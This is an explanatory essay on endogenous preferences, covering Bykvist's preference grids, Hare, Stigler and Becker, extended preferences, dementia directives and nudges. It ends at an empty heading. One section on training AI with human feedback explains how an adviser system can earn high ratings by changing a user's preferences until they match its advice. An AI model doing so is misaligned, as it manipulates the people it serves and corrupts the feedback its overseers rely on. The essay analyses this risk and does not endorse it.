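# Endogenous preferences: whose values count when an intervention changes the preferences used to judge it

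## How an outcome can produce the preferences that judge it

An endogenous preference is one that someone uses to judge an outcome and that the outcome, or the process leading to it, helped to produce. Economists often use the term more broadly for any taste shaped partly by institutions, advertising, learning or habit, whereas standard models of choice treat tastes as fixed. The narrower sense matters whenever people measure success by whether preferences are satisfied, as in many theories of well-being and in the training of AI systems on users' ratings. If an act changes what a person wants, she may later be satisfied as much because her preferences changed as because the result was good.

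Suppose Mara lives in a city and likes it, but an adviser urges her to move to a farm. She has doubts, but she expects a few years of farm life to change her preferences. If she stays, she will keep her present preferences and rate city life at 7 and farm life at 4. If she moves, she will come to rate city life at 2 and farm life at 6.

| | Life in the city | Life on the farm |
|---|---|---|
| Mara if she stays | 7 | 4 |
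| Mara if she moves | 2 | 6 |

Each row shows how one possible Mara rates the lives, and each column shows how one life is rated. Only one of the rows will ever describe a real person's attitudes, since Mara cannot both stay and move. We can call these possible Maras her "staying self" and her "moving self", and the Mara who makes the decision her "earlier self". As in Moreno's (2025) *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, "selves" here means versions of one person who hold different sets of attitudes, with no claim about personal identity. Mara's earlier self shares the ratings of her staying self, but this need not be so in other cases, because staying put can change people too. The table also assumes that Mara can foresee how she would rate the farm, which may be impossible for what philosophers call transformative experiences.

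The layout follows a grid from Bykvist (2007), *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*. His example is a philosopher choosing between a teaching post in Oxford and life as a folk fiddler in Sweden, who would come to prefer whichever life he chose. In Bykvist's grid, a positive number means a favourable attitude to a life, a negative number means an unfavourable one, and zero means indifference. Within a row, the life with the higher number is preferred. These definitions don't justify comparing numbers between rows, and Bykvist says explicitly that he does not assume such comparisons at that stage.

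Comparing ratings between Mara's two selves requires assuming a common scale, and that assumption still needs a defence. The staying self rates her own life 7 and the moving self rates hers 6, so comparing these numbers favours staying. But if the two selves' ratings have no common unit, doubling the moving self's ratings from 2 and 6 to 4 and 12 represents her preferences equally well. She still prefers the farm, yet the comparison now favours moving, even though neither self has changed her mind.

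### Self-endorsing and self-defeating change

Mara's case is one of self-endorsing change, because living with either option would make her prefer it to the alternative. If the ratings were reversed, living with either option would instead make her prefer the other.

| | Life in the city | Life on the farm |
|---|---|---|
| Mara if she stays | 4 | 7 |
| Mara if she moves | 6 | 2 |

Here the change is self-defeating, because living with either option leads a person to prefer the other. Mara will long for the farm if she stays and for the city if she moves. Bykvist's example is a person wondering whether to marry. If they married, they would adopt exacting ideals of marriage, find their own marriage wanting and prefer to be single. If they stayed single, they would ask less of marriage and prefer to be married. Bykvist (2006) had earlier asked, in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, what prudence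 recommends to someone whose actions will shape her preferences in this way.

With two options, two possible selves and no ties, the only other possibility is that both selves rank the lives in the same order. Their ratings may still differ a good deal. In one of Bykvist's grids, the first self rates the two lives 10 and 5, while the second rates them 20 and 10. The intensity of the attitudes may have changed, but which life ranks higher does not depend on which self we consult.

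Both tables show why later approval can be poor evidence. Suppose Mara moves, and two years later the adviser cites her contentment as proof that the advice was good. In the self-endorsing case, she would also have approved of staying. An observer who knew the table could have predicted her approval whichever option she took, so her approval is no evidence of which option was better. Regret in the self-defeating case is uninformative for the same reason. Her report is sincere and may be accurate about how she now feels, but it could help settle the comparison only if her preferences had some standing that those of her other possible self lacked.

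### What counts as a change of preference

Much of what people loosely call a change of preference does not change what they want for its own sake. Suppose Mara values quiet and dislikes long journeys, and rejects the farm because she believes it is three hours from her sister. She then learns of a railway line that cuts the journey to forty minutes, and thinks better of the farm. She wanted quiet and short journeys all along, and the new information changed only her view of where to find them. Her earlier self would have agreed with her later self if she had known about the railway, so no conflict between them remains.

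Circumstances can also change while tastes stay fixed. If Mara's employer closes its city office, the farm may become the better choice by her existing standards, because the city no longer offers what she liked about it. A passing mood is different from either kind of change. After a week of sirens and broken sleep, she may say she would leave tomorrow, but no longer mean it once she has rested by Sunday.

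In a real change of preference, Mara comes to care about the orchard and the seasons for themselves and stops caring about the theatre, while her job, the journey times and her knowledge of both lives stay the same. New facts may also cause such a change. News of a friend's death can leave a sociable person with no taste for company, although it gives her no reason to think company less enjoyable than she had supposed. The distinction depends on whether the news changes what she wants or only corrects a belief about how to get it.

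In 1977, the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed explaining apparent changes of taste without assuming that basic tastes change. On their account of heroin addiction, the addict wants euphoria as much as he ever did, but past use has made it harder to produce. Such an explanation can usually be constructed, and sometimes it is the better one. A person who drops last year's fashion, for example, may have wanted social distinction throughout. But each new case requires hidden goods and extra assumptions, and for heroin the explanation fits poorly with the drug's known effects on the nervous system, on which a person's wants depend. This report covers cases where the simpler explanation, that the person has come to want something else, is more plausible.

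Most of the familiar causes of such change are ordinary. Through habit, a year of rising at five can turn a chore into a part of the day that Mara would miss. Through adaptation, someone who cannot leave a place may gradually stop wanting what it lacks. Upbringing shapes preferences before there is an adult to consult, so a child raised on the farm may never have had city preferences for the farm to displace. Persuasion can change preferences before the outcome arrives, and Mara's adviser may have talked her into rural tastes while she still lived in the city.

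The wording of a question also belongs on the list, although it may not change an existing preference. Psychologists call it a framing effect when people choose differently between the same options because the options are described differently. If the adviser asks Mara whether she wants to "escape" the city, and a friend asks whether she wants to "abandon" it, she may give different answers on the same afternoon. It would be odd to conclude that her deepest wants had changed twice. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct preferences from their reasons and values rather than consulting a finished ranking. On that view, Mara may have had no settled preference before the question, and the wording helped create the one she reported. Anyone who then treats her answer as the standard faces the same difficulty as with a changed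 preference.

A preference can change without being endogenous, however. Moreno takes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel the example of someone who favours adventure in youth and quiet in old age. If the person would have come to prefer quiet with age whatever life they led, their choice of life did not produce that preference, and it can serve as a fixed standard for judging the possible lives. Nagel's two selves also both exist, one after the other, whereas Mara's staying and moving selves would occupy the same years, and her choice determines which one will exist.

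### Wanting now and wanting later

When Mara gives the farm a 4 today, she might mean that farm life would suit her current tastes badly. Or she might mean that she doesn't want to end up living on a farm, whatever her tastes are by then.

R. M. Hare, the British moral philosopher whose *Moral Thinking* (1981) based a form of utilitarianism on the satisfaction of preferences, distinguished preferences by when a person has them and what time they concern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* describes three kinds. A now-for-now preference concerns a person's present state, such as Mara's wish to see her friends this evening. A now-for-then preference is one she has today about her future, such as the wish to be living among those friends at sixty. A then-for-then preference is one she will have in the future about her life at that time. At sixty, on the farm, she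 may want to be left alone with her trees. The last two wishes concern the same years of her life and cannot both come true.

People easily mistake a now-for-now preference for a now-for-then one. Moreno imagines someone who loves grapes and knows that she will dislike them when she is old. If she rates "grapes in old age" highly, she is probably picturing how grapes would taste to her today and doesn't actually want her older self to eat them. Once she sees this, she can happily let her older self choose her own fruit. If Mara's 4 also reflects a now-for-now preference, she may not disagree with her moving self.

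Other attitudes apply even to futures in which the person no longer holds them. Bykvist points out that his desire to be honest and healthy covers even a future in which he has become dishonest and lazy and no longer has that desire. He thinks personal ideals are typically like this. If Mara regards city life as part of an ideal of political engagement, learning that she would be a contented farmer does not answer her objection, and her contentment may even be what she objects to.

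Hare's own rule for prudence judges a later time by the preferences the person will have then. As Hajdin (1990) reports in *External and Now-For-Then Preferences in Hare's Theory*, Hare required that we always have an overriding preference now for the greatest satisfaction of our now-for-now and then-for-then preferences taken together. Mara's present wishes about her life at sixty therefore carry no weight of their own. Hajdin remarks that the requirement can easily look ad hoc. It also raises a different problem in Mara's case, because what she will want at sixty depends on whether she moves. There are two possible sets of then-for-then preferences, each satisfied by the life that produces it. Choosing between them by the amount of satisfaction means comparing the staying self's 7 with the moving self's 6, and the table does not support comparisons across rows. Hare more or less assumed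 that the strength of different people's preferences can be measured on a common scale, which Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, calls highly contentious. Comparing two possible selves of one person requires a similar assumption.

Hare held that if I fully know what I would prefer in some hypothetical case, I must now have a preference about that case with the same direction and strength. So if Mara fully grasps how she would feel as a farmer, she must already want to live on the farm if she becomes that farmer. Rabinowicz doubts that this always holds. If I were a sadist, I would want to cause pain, but knowing this does not make me want now that I should cause pain in that case. Even where the principle is acceptable, it gives Mara only a preference about where to live if she has the farmer's tastes. It does not settle whether she should acquire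 those tastes. She may also have a preference about which preferences to have, which philosophers call a meta-preference.

### When the rating trains the adviser

If the adviser is software, Mara's later approval may be used to train it. In machine learning, a policy is a rule that determines what a system does in each situation. A reward function assigns a number to what happens at each step, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total. Good advice is too loosely defined for anyone to write its reward function by hand, so developers often train on human feedback. In a common version, people compare pairs of the system's outputs, and developers fit a reward function that predicts those judgements, then train the policy to score well on it.

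Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that this practice treats human preferences as static, along with other idealisations. They describe the model of choice that usually links a person's judgements to the reward function, in which the probability of choosing an option *c* is

P(*c*) ∝ exp(β E[U(*c*)]),

where E[U(*c*)] is the option's expected utility for the person and β measures how reliably she picks what she values more. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes ever closer to always choosing the best option. With β set at 1 and the ratings from the first table, Mara after the move picks the farm over the city about 98 per cent of the time. Had she stayed, she would have picked the city about 95 per cent of the time. A developer who surveys her after the move and fits a single fixed U will therefore conclude, with great confidence, that she prefers farms. The same developer,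 surveying the Mara who stayed, would have reached the opposite conclusion with almost equal confidence.

The formula allows for error in Mara's choices, but it has no term for the adviser's influence on her before she made them. The interaction may have changed the person who gives feedback on it, whether over two years on a farm or in one persuasive conversation. A high rating is likely whether the adviser found out what Mara wanted and helped her get it or changed what she wanted until it matched the advice, and the training process rewards the system equally in both cases.

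## Whether preferences that vary with the outcome can say which outcome is better

Before asking which Mara to believe, we should ask whether preferences like hers can rank the two lives at all. Bykvist argues that when a person's attitudes depend on the life she leads, the claim that her desires determine what is good for her conflicts with the claim that she must prefer whatever is better for her. Many people hold the first claim, and adding the second seems a small step. His 2010 version of the argument has three premises.

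1. Desires determine what is good for a person: a life is good for her if and only if she would favour it while living it.
2. A person must prefer what is better for her: if one life is better for her than another, she would rank it higher while living it.
3. Her attitudes to the lives vary with the life she leads.

"Favouring" a life means having a positive attitude to it, which is more than preferring it to its absence. Most people would rather not have a headache, but Bykvist points out that their attitude to not having one is neutral. If a preference were enough, someone could improve her life by acquiring new aversions to headaches and then not getting headaches.

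The conflict is clear in his marriage case, where a person comes to prefer whichever option they did not choose. One of his grids fits this case as follows.

| | Married life | Single life |
|---|---|---|
| If she marries | −2 | 0 |
| If she stays single | 8 | 6 |

If she marries, she will dislike her life, so by the first premise the married life is not good for her. If she stays single, she will like her life, so the single life is good for her. A life that is good for someone is better for her than one that isn't, so the single life is better. By the second premise, then, she would prefer the single life while living it. But in the bottom row she would prefer to be married, 8 to 6. The derivation uses only the difference between liking a life and disliking it, without comparing numbers across rows, so doubts about a common scale don't affect it.

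Mara's first table contains a milder version of the problem. If each life is scored by the self who lives it, the city wins by 7 to 6. Yet the Mara who moves prefers the farm by 6 to 2, so this scoring implies that a contented farmer would have been better off in the city. Since both scores are positive, this verdict does need a common scale. In the self-defeating table, the same scoring favours the city by 4 to 2, but the Mara who lives in the city would rank that life below the farm, as in the marriage case.

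Bykvist had earlier used a different second premise, which he calls Dominance: if a person would prefer one life to another whichever of the two she led, it is better for her. This sounds close to undeniable, but it can conflict with the first premise, even though it applies only when both selves rank the lives the same way. If the top row of the marriage grid is changed to 0 and −2, she would, if married, be indifferent to her marriage and dislike the thought of being single. Both selves then prefer marriage, so Dominance implies that marriage is better for her. But she would feel nothing for the married life while living it and would like the single life while living that, so by the first premise marriage cannot be better.

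### Remedies that fail

Perhaps the selves would agree if they knew more. A person may want to marry only on condition that she would still want it once married, and will drop the wish if she learns that she wouldn't. Bykvist grants this, but personal ideals usually carry no such condition, and two well-informed selves with different ideals may still disagree. A theorist could guarantee agreement by defining ideal desires as those that track what is objectively desirable, but then the objective facts, not the desires, would determine which outcome is better.

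One could also hold that the city is better relative to the staying self and the farm is better relative to the moving self. This view is consistent, but it only restates the table, and Mara wanted to know which life is better for her.

If we defer to Mara's actual preferences, the city is better if she stays and the farm is better if she moves. She can't learn which life is better until she knows which she will choose, and by then she has nothing left to deliberate about. The rule does worse in the self-defeating case, where whichever life Mara leads, the other is better for her, and would stop being better if she led it. Bykvist considers judging every outcome by the preferences people have in our world, even outcomes in which their preferences would have been different. This gives a stable answer, but it judges a person's other possible lives by tastes she would not have had in them. It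 also gives no answer about a child who was never conceived, since that child has no actual preferences.

Rankings of lives omit whether each life is good or bad, a distinction economists might prefer to drop. Suppose a person would rate both of two lives at −20 if she led the first and both at 20 if she led the second. Each self is indifferent between them, so on rankings alone the lives are equally good, although she would detest the first and love the second. Dominance, which counts one life as better than another when the selves in both lives prefer it, can also produce a cycle. Suppose a person could lead life A, B or C. In A she ranks C above A above B; in B she ranks A above B above C; in C she ranks B above C above A. The selves in A and B both prefer A to B, the selves in B and C both prefer B to C, and the selves in C and A both prefer C to A. Dominance therefore makes A better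 than B, B better than C, and C better than A, even though each self's ranking is consistent.

On another family of theories, several cells of the table count towards each life. Adding up Mara's columns gives the city 9 and the farm 10, which reverses the verdict of 7 to 6. (Richard Pettigrew's weighted average of a person's selves is similar to this sum but more careful.) Bykvist objects that this approach counts the attitudes of selves with no stake in the comparison. Suppose a person would rate one life at 0 and another at 20, whichever of them she led. The second is plainly better. Now suppose a third life is available, and if she led it she would rate the first two at 50 and 5. The column totals become 50 and 45, so the first life ranks higher because of attitudes she would have only if she led neither.

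Reading along the rows instead lets us account for regret. In a simple version, the value of a life is the person's rating of it minus the amount by which she rates the best alternative higher. Someone who rates her own life at 20 and can imagine a blissful one at 100 then scores −60, even if nobody could have given her the blissful life. The penalty also counts regret twice, because the ratings in the grid are attitudes to a whole life, including any regret it contains.

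### Scoring each life by the self who lives it

Bykvist ends by reading the table along its diagonal, so that each possible self judges only the life she would lead. One life is better for a person than another if she would favour it more while living it than she would favour the other while living that one. How Mara would have felt about the farm had she never gone there is irrelevant to how good farm life is for her. This ranking doesn't change with her choice, and it keeps the link between desire and what is good, but it drops the requirement that she prefer the better life. In the marriage case, the single life is better for her even though she would wish she had married.

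This theory needs no common scale when the selves' attitudes differ in sign, but it needs one for Mara, who would like either life. Bykvist replies that people make such comparisons all the time, as when they judge that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. He adds that to favour something is to prefer it to something one is indifferent to, so anyone willing to compare the strength of two selves' preferences can also compare their favourings. This shows that his rivals are no better off, but it doesn't supply the scale, and without one the theory can't rank 7 against 6.

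If we judge an intervention by the diagonal, it can also make an outcome better by raising the person's rating of it. If Mara's adviser is persuasive enough to make her rate farm life at 8 once she lives there, the farm becomes the better life for her by this standard. Bykvist's model assumes that all the attitudes in the grid are already rational, autonomous and authentic, which would rule out some persuasion. Using the diagonal therefore requires a separate test of how the preferences were formed.

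The model also assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout a given life, but Mara would arrive at the farm with city tastes and come to like it slowly. In *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, Mariqueo-Russell criticises the view that a desire counts according to its strength when it is fulfilled. On that view, a driver may gain more from shouting at another motorist than from finishing a book he has moderately wanted to finish for years. Mariqueo-Russell would instead count a desire's average strength and how long the person holds it. The farm's score would then include Mara's reluctant early years, which a survey taken in year ten would miss.

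### Denying that basic tastes change

The conflict depends on attitudes that vary. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed to do without such attitudes by keeping one utility function fixed and letting experience change what a person gets out of goods. For example, past listening makes music easier to enjoy, while past heroin use makes euphoria harder to produce.

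Mara's table can be rebuilt this way. Let her want just one thing, enjoyment of her surroundings, and let

enjoyment = *h* × *k*,

where *h* is her free hours in a week and *k* is what she has learned to get from an hour in a given place. She has ten free hours wherever she lives. As a city dweller her *k* is 0.7 for the city and 0.4 for the farm, which yields the familiar 7 and 4. Years of farming raise her *k* for the farm to 0.6, while her *k* for the city falls to 0.2 as friends disperse and she loses the habit of crowds. This yields the 2 and 6 of the moving self. All four numbers now measure the same thing, so the comparison of 7 with 6 is legitimate and Mara was better off in the city. Her later self can agree. She prefers the farm only because she is no longer any good at living in town.

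Some changes of taste don't change how a person ranks outcomes overall. In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Alex Voorhoeve describes a hedonist who plans a birthday dinner at a fish restaurant but prefers steak by the time the day arrives. Both before and after the change, she ranks every combination of meal and palate by the pleasure it gives her, so there is no puzzle about which meal is better for her.

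But after the move, Mara might refuse to have her old feeling for the city back, even if she had to give up nothing for it, because she no longer thinks theatres and parties are worth caring about. The model can't explain this refusal, because regaining the feeling could only add to her enjoyment in the model. To explain it, we would have to add another hidden good, perhaps a peace of mind that her old tastes would disturb.

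The model's common scale is also an assumption. Doubling the later values of *k*, like doubling the moving self's ratings, would reverse the conclusion about which outcome is better without changing any choice Mara makes between city and farm. Her choices between the places and a third good, such as money, could determine the numbers only if moving left her enjoyment of that good unchanged, which is again an assumption.

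Callahan (2001), in an article also called *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, finds startling Stigler and Becker's claim that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". Someone who liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla this year would ordinarily say that her tastes had changed. The claim is easier to defend as a rule for economists, because a theorist who may posit a new taste whenever behaviour changes can explain anything. But a function that predicts what people buy does not necessarily measure how well their lives go, which is what Mara's question is about.

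### A common scale through extended preferences

Even if people's tastes differ, they might share a ranking of lives and tastes taken together. An extended preference is a preference among combinations of person, tastes and circumstances. Mara might prefer being a city dweller with city tastes to being a farmer with a farmer's tastes, or the reverse. The economist John Harsanyi held that everyone would have the same extended preferences if fully informed. If he was right, we could use those preferences to rank different people's situations, and use shared preferences over gambles between situations to measure how far apart they are. The same method would put Mara's 7 and 6 on one scale.

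*Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) reports an argument by Harsanyi that starts from the premise that differences in preference have causes. If one person prefers an adventurous life with a taste for adventure, and another prefers a quiet life with a taste for quiet, Harsanyi's argument implies that the options have been described too coarsely. Once each option also includes the upbringing and temperament that would produce the taste, the disagreement should disappear.

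They follow the philosopher John Broome in rejecting that last step. In Broome's example, Olga values intellectual achievement and Neil values high earnings. Even if we include in the options everything that would make someone love banking, Olga will still rank the banker's life below the academic's, because her own history still shapes her preferences. The causes described in an option are different from the causes that shape the preferences of the person judging it.

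Greaves and Lederman show how combining people's differing extended preferences into a single ranking can fail. Suppose Olga and Neil would each do better, by their own preferences, in a boom than in a slump, but everyone would rather be Olga in the slump than Neil in the boom, and would rather be Neil in the slump than Olga in the boom. A preference theory has to respect each person's ranking of their own situations, and it would be perverse to override a ranking that everybody shares. No single ranking can do both, because it would have to put Olga in the boom above Olga in the slump, Olga in the slump above Neil in the boom, Neil in the boom above Neil in the slump, and Neil in the slump above Olga in the boom.

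The circle cannot arise if everyone accepts each person's own ranking of that person's possible lives. Greaves and Lederman find no good argument that rational people must do so, and Olga's case gives a reason to doubt it. She may think so little of a banker's wants that she now prefers that they be frustrated if she ever comes to have them. While she loves the city, Mara could feel the same about the wants she would have as a farmer.

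A defender can insist that ideally rational people never rank a worse life above a better one. If they can still disagree when neither life is better, any disagreement shows that the lives cannot be compared, so one person who regards education as a curse is enough to keep more education from counting as an improvement. If they must always agree, the ranking is complete, but oddly, what Robert would ideally prefer can depend on whether Sarah, a stranger, exists. The account is also circular, since a life is better because rational people prefer it, and they count as rational partly because they prefer what is better.

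Greaves and Lederman set aside changes of taste within one life as an unsolved problem for preference theories generally. They note that extended preferences would have helped with this problem too if they had worked, because each phase of a person's tastes could be treated as a separate individual. They sketch two replacements. The first scores a life by its position in the person's own ranking. If the city and the farm are the only lives ranked, each of Mara's selves puts her own life first, so the two lives tie however strongly either self feels. The second takes the strength of a desire as a basic fact that can be compared between people. Bykvist's diagonal needs something like this, but hardly anyone has developed the idea in detail.

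### A public standard

Voorhoeve thinks that because extended preferences, which rank combinations of life and tastes, can change, we should find another way to judge which outcome is better. His example is Paul, a struggling artist who could become a successful banker with a banker's values. Voorhoeve scales each set of preferences from 0 for the worst combination to 1 for the best. By his present values, Paul rates his life as an artist at 0.8 and life as a banker with a banker's values at 0.3. If he became a banker, he would rate the banker's life with those values at 1.

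If we judge each life by the values Paul has while living it, the change raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1. An intervention that helped him stay an artist would then count for less than one that turned him into a banker, although he cares a great deal about which values he has. Judging both lives by his present values avoids this, but after the change it means judging his life by values he has given up. Voorhoeve stipulates that no coercion, oppression or damage to Paul's reasoning caused the change, so neither set of values can be dismissed on those grounds.

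For questions of justice, Voorhoeve proposes a list of goods that people with very different values can recognise as important: health, leisure, wealth, developing one's abilities, life with family and friends, and success in one's main endeavours. The list would also include the conditions that allow people to keep or develop the tastes they want to have. The usual objection is that a single list, with the same weights for everyone, overrides each person's own view of what is good for her. Voorhoeve replies that when that view changes, no measure of preference satisfaction can fully respect it either.

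An official comparing Mara's two lives would therefore look at her health, her free time and her friendships, and an adviser could not improve the result merely by making her like the farm. But the comparison still depends partly on her tastes, because moving would change her main endeavours and therefore what counts as success in them. The items on the list also need weights, and people who agree that health and leisure both matter may disagree about how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

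### What each theory has to give up

Bykvist's argument shows that the three premises cannot all be true, but it leaves open whether desires matter to well-being. The main theories differ over which premise is false. Hedonists, who identify well-being with pleasure, and objective-list theorists, who identify it with goods such as knowledge and friendship, deny that desires determine what is good for a person. Economists who keep only rankings deny this too, since they give no separate weight to whether a person likes her life. Stigler and Becker deny that basic attitudes vary, and Harsanyi denies that preferences over lives and tastes together vary. Bykvist drops the requirement that a person prefer the better life.

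On mixed theories, a good life must be both worthwhile and endorsed by the person living it. But as Bykvist notes, two lives may be equally worthwhile, and if the person's preference is then supposed to break the tie, someone still has to decide which of her possible preferences to use.

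## Judging by the self before the change or the self after it

Mara could choose between her possible preferences by when she holds them, using either those she has when she makes the decision or those she will have after living with the result. People already use both rules. Executors follow the wishes a person had when writing a will, and companies use satisfaction surveys to find out what customers think after a purchase.

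### A promise against one's own future

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit large estates in a few years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will transfer the land automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports, he also tells her to think of him as having ceased to exist if he loses these ideals.

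Suppose he does lose his ideals, and at forty-five asks his wife to release him. Someone who has received a promise can normally waive it, and the older man has the young socialist's name, memories and marriage. Parfit suggests that his wife may still feel bound, because she made the promise to the young man and only he could release her. The promise protects the young man's ideals from his older self, who would otherwise be free to give them up. Telling the young Russian that he will be a contented landowner would not reassure him, because that is what he is afraid of becoming.

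Part of the case's appeal comes from its politics. Suppose instead that a young aristocrat despises the peasants, fears that travel and reading will soften him, and has his wife promise never to let him give any land away. He is as sincere as the socialist and as attached to his ideals, but few people would want his wife to hold him to them. If the earlier self had authority simply because it came first, both wives would have equally good reason to keep their promises. The socialist's wife can also appeal to the peasants' claim to the land, which doesn't depend on what her husband wants at any age.

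Mara's choice mainly concerns her own life, and nobody has promised her anything. But her earlier self has another advantage, since the adviser did not produce her preference for the city, while he may well have produced her later contentment on the farm. Other people and circumstances shaped her earlier preference, but he can't cite it to make his advice look better.

### Advance directives in dementia

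In an advance directive, a person states how others should treat her if she loses the capacity to decide for herself. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended the authority of such documents by distinguishing experiential interests, which are interests in enjoying oneself and avoiding pain, from critical interests, which are interests in living up to one's convictions about what makes a life good. A woman may enjoy playing cards without thinking that her life would be worse if she never played again, but she may think that neglecting her children would make it worse, however pleasant her days were.

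Dworkin's main example was Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described in print. She painted the same picture over and over, read mystery novels without following them, and seemed remarkably happy. Dworkin imagined that Margo, while competent, had refused in advance any treatment for a life-threatening illness she contracted after developing dementia. In his view, doctors who treated her would violate her autonomy. He argued that autonomy protects a person's ability to shape her life by her convictions, and that since Margo had lost that ability, only her earlier use of it counted. He also thought her critical interests survived her loss of interest in them, so a longer and more pleasant life might still be worse for her. He acknowledged that others might have different reasons for treating her.

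Rebecca Dresser, an American legal scholar, replied in 1995 that many people take life day by day and have no strong wish for it to form a coherent whole. People who sign directives may also know little about what dementia will be like. Unlike a competent patient who refuses treatment, Margo can no longer learn more from her doctor and revise her decision. Dresser thought doctors and the state owe something to the patient as she is now, whose enjoyment is real. She also raised the possibility that severe dementia breaks so many psychological connections that the patient is no longer the person who signed.

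On this last point, the idea behind the Russian's promise counts against Dworkin. If the landowner is a different person from the socialist, he can't release the socialist's wife from her promise. By the same reasoning, if the patient is a different person from the woman who signed the directive, the signer had no more right than a stranger to refuse medicine on the patient's behalf.

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska (1999) questioned Dworkin's assumption that patients who have lost their grasp of life as a whole have only experiential interests left. She argued that to value something, a person must think it worth wanting and think it would be a loss to stop wanting it, neither of which requires a view of their whole life. She gives the example of a man with Alzheimer's who dismissed his day centre's games as filler but was proud to take part in a psychologist's research. He still had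 values, even if he might need help acting on them. For patients like him, a directive may override present values as well as present pleasures.

In *Dementia, decision-making, and changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) thinks that advancing dementia makes people's beliefs about the outcomes of their options less reliable, but he finds it less plausible that it makes their values less legitimate. For twenty years he has helped run a club for adults with cognitive and learning disabilities, where carers help members find ways to get what they want and are rarely tempted to give them different aims. He suspects that people treat someone with dementia differently because they compare her with her earlier self and see her as diminished.

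He still allows the earlier self some authority. Suppose a woman's living will leaves her estate to her family, but after talking to a carer she wants to leave it to a charity. Her earlier selves made sacrifices to build up that estate, so she may owe their wishes some weight. Such an obligation is harder to find when a lifelong vegetarian asks for meat. The young Russian can't appeal to sacrifice either, because he will inherit his land.

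### The cost of lock-in

Giving the earlier self the last word can produce lock-in, which means holding a person or a society to the preferences of one moment and preventing or ignoring later changes of mind. Pettigrew quotes the philosopher Richard Brandt, who thought it would be strange to decide what to do for oneself partly by what one wanted ten years ago. Parfit had once wanted to be a poet, and thought it would be strange to devote his late twenties to poetry after he had stopped wanting to. If his earlier preference had been binding, he would have had to do so anyway.

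The rule also doesn't specify which earlier self should have authority. Suppose that at fifteen Mara had sworn never to leave her village. If the earliest self has authority, her preference for the city should never have counted. If authority belongs to whoever is making the decision, it passes to Mara the farmer as soon as she has a decision to make, and her earlier objections to farm life no longer count.

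Lock-in does most harm when the later self has learned something. The prejudiced aristocrat might meet peasants on his travels and come to respect them, and his promise would then bind him to a prejudice he formed in ignorance. A defender of the earlier self could make an exception for changes that come from learning, but then the later self's authority would depend on how its preferences changed, regardless of when it held them.

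### Better off, as judged by themselves

Policymakers who steer people's choices usually appeal to the later self. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defended nudges, which are interventions such as defaults, reminders and warnings that influence a choice without removing any option. They said nudges should "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017), Sunstein concedes that this standard leaves open whether to use people's judgement before the nudge or after it. Four of his examples show when the difference matters.

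| Person | Before the nudge | Nudge | After the nudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edna | Wants to join a pension plan but hasn't got round to it | Automatic enrolment | Glad |
| Ted | Wants to stop smoking but can't | Graphic pictures on cigarette packets | Stops, and is glad |
| Jonathan | Likes using his phone while driving | Vivid warnings | Stops, and can't imagine why anyone does it |
| Mary | Seems to have no preference between health plans | Automatic enrolment in a cheap plan, or in a comprehensive one | Prefers whichever plan she has |

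Edna and Ted get what they already wanted, so it makes no difference whether we ask them before or after the intervention. Jonathan's earlier and later selves disagree, although the warnings may only have corrected his beliefs about the danger. Mary's case is harder because she has no earlier preference to consult and would approve of either plan once she had it. The same is true of Thomas, a patient unsure about an operation. He has the operation if his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing, but declines it if his doctor stresses what he could lose by agreeing, and he could be satisfied afterward in either case.

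In a 2016 essay, the British economist Robert Sugden asked which judgement the test refers to. As Sunstein reports, he considered two answers. The first is the judgement of someone who knows she has a self-control problem and wants help with it. Sugden accepted this reading but thought it covered few cases. The second is her "latent preferences", which she would act on if she were free of error and bias. Sugden argued that a nudge is simply paternalistic on this reading. The reading also assumes that she has a rational self with stable preferences and that faulty psychology keeps her from acting on them. Sugden thinks this assumption has no adequate basis in psychology.

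Sugden had questioned whether people have stable preferences before *Nudge* appeared. In *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, Sugden (2005) describes an experiment by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec. The experimenters played participants an unpleasant noise and asked whether they would listen again for a sum taken from the first three digits of their social security number. Participants then named the lowest payment they would accept for hearing more of the noise. Those whose numbers were above the median asked for 60 per cent more than the others, although everyone knew where the sum came from and had already heard the noise. Sugden suggests that participants may not have had a true price that removing the number's influence would have revealed.

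Sunstein replies that self-control problems are common. In his online survey of about 200 people, 70 per cent agreed that they had a self-control issue, large or small, and 22 per cent disagreed. He calls the survey preliminary, and people can admit to a weakness without wanting an official's help with it. He also says that he and Thaler meant the test to limit what paternalists may do, not to answer the charge of paternalism, since they embrace a mild form of it. He compares a good nudge to a GPS device, which may find a better route than the driver would but lets her choose the destination. This answers Sugden only when people already have a goal, and Mary has none until the default gives her one.

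Sunstein describes Gretchen, who enjoys high-calorie lunches until her employer puts salad and fruit at the front of the cafeteria, after which she chooses those and enjoys them. He thinks the test can still rule out some interventions in cases like hers. If she had disliked the salad, the new layout would have failed. But the test offers less protection as influence grows stronger, because an intervention that reliably makes people like its results can hardly fail. Sunstein himself mentions the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where the defeated hero comes to love Big Brother.

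He suggests that planners should then examine people's welfare directly, or find out what well-informed people pick when they have to choose actively. The second method could work well for health plans. An official could ask a sample of people to compare premiums and likely bills and choose a plan with no default, then make the most popular plan the default for everyone else. At least the default being evaluated would not have influenced their choices. The method works only if people can become well informed before they choose.

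### When nobody can know in advance

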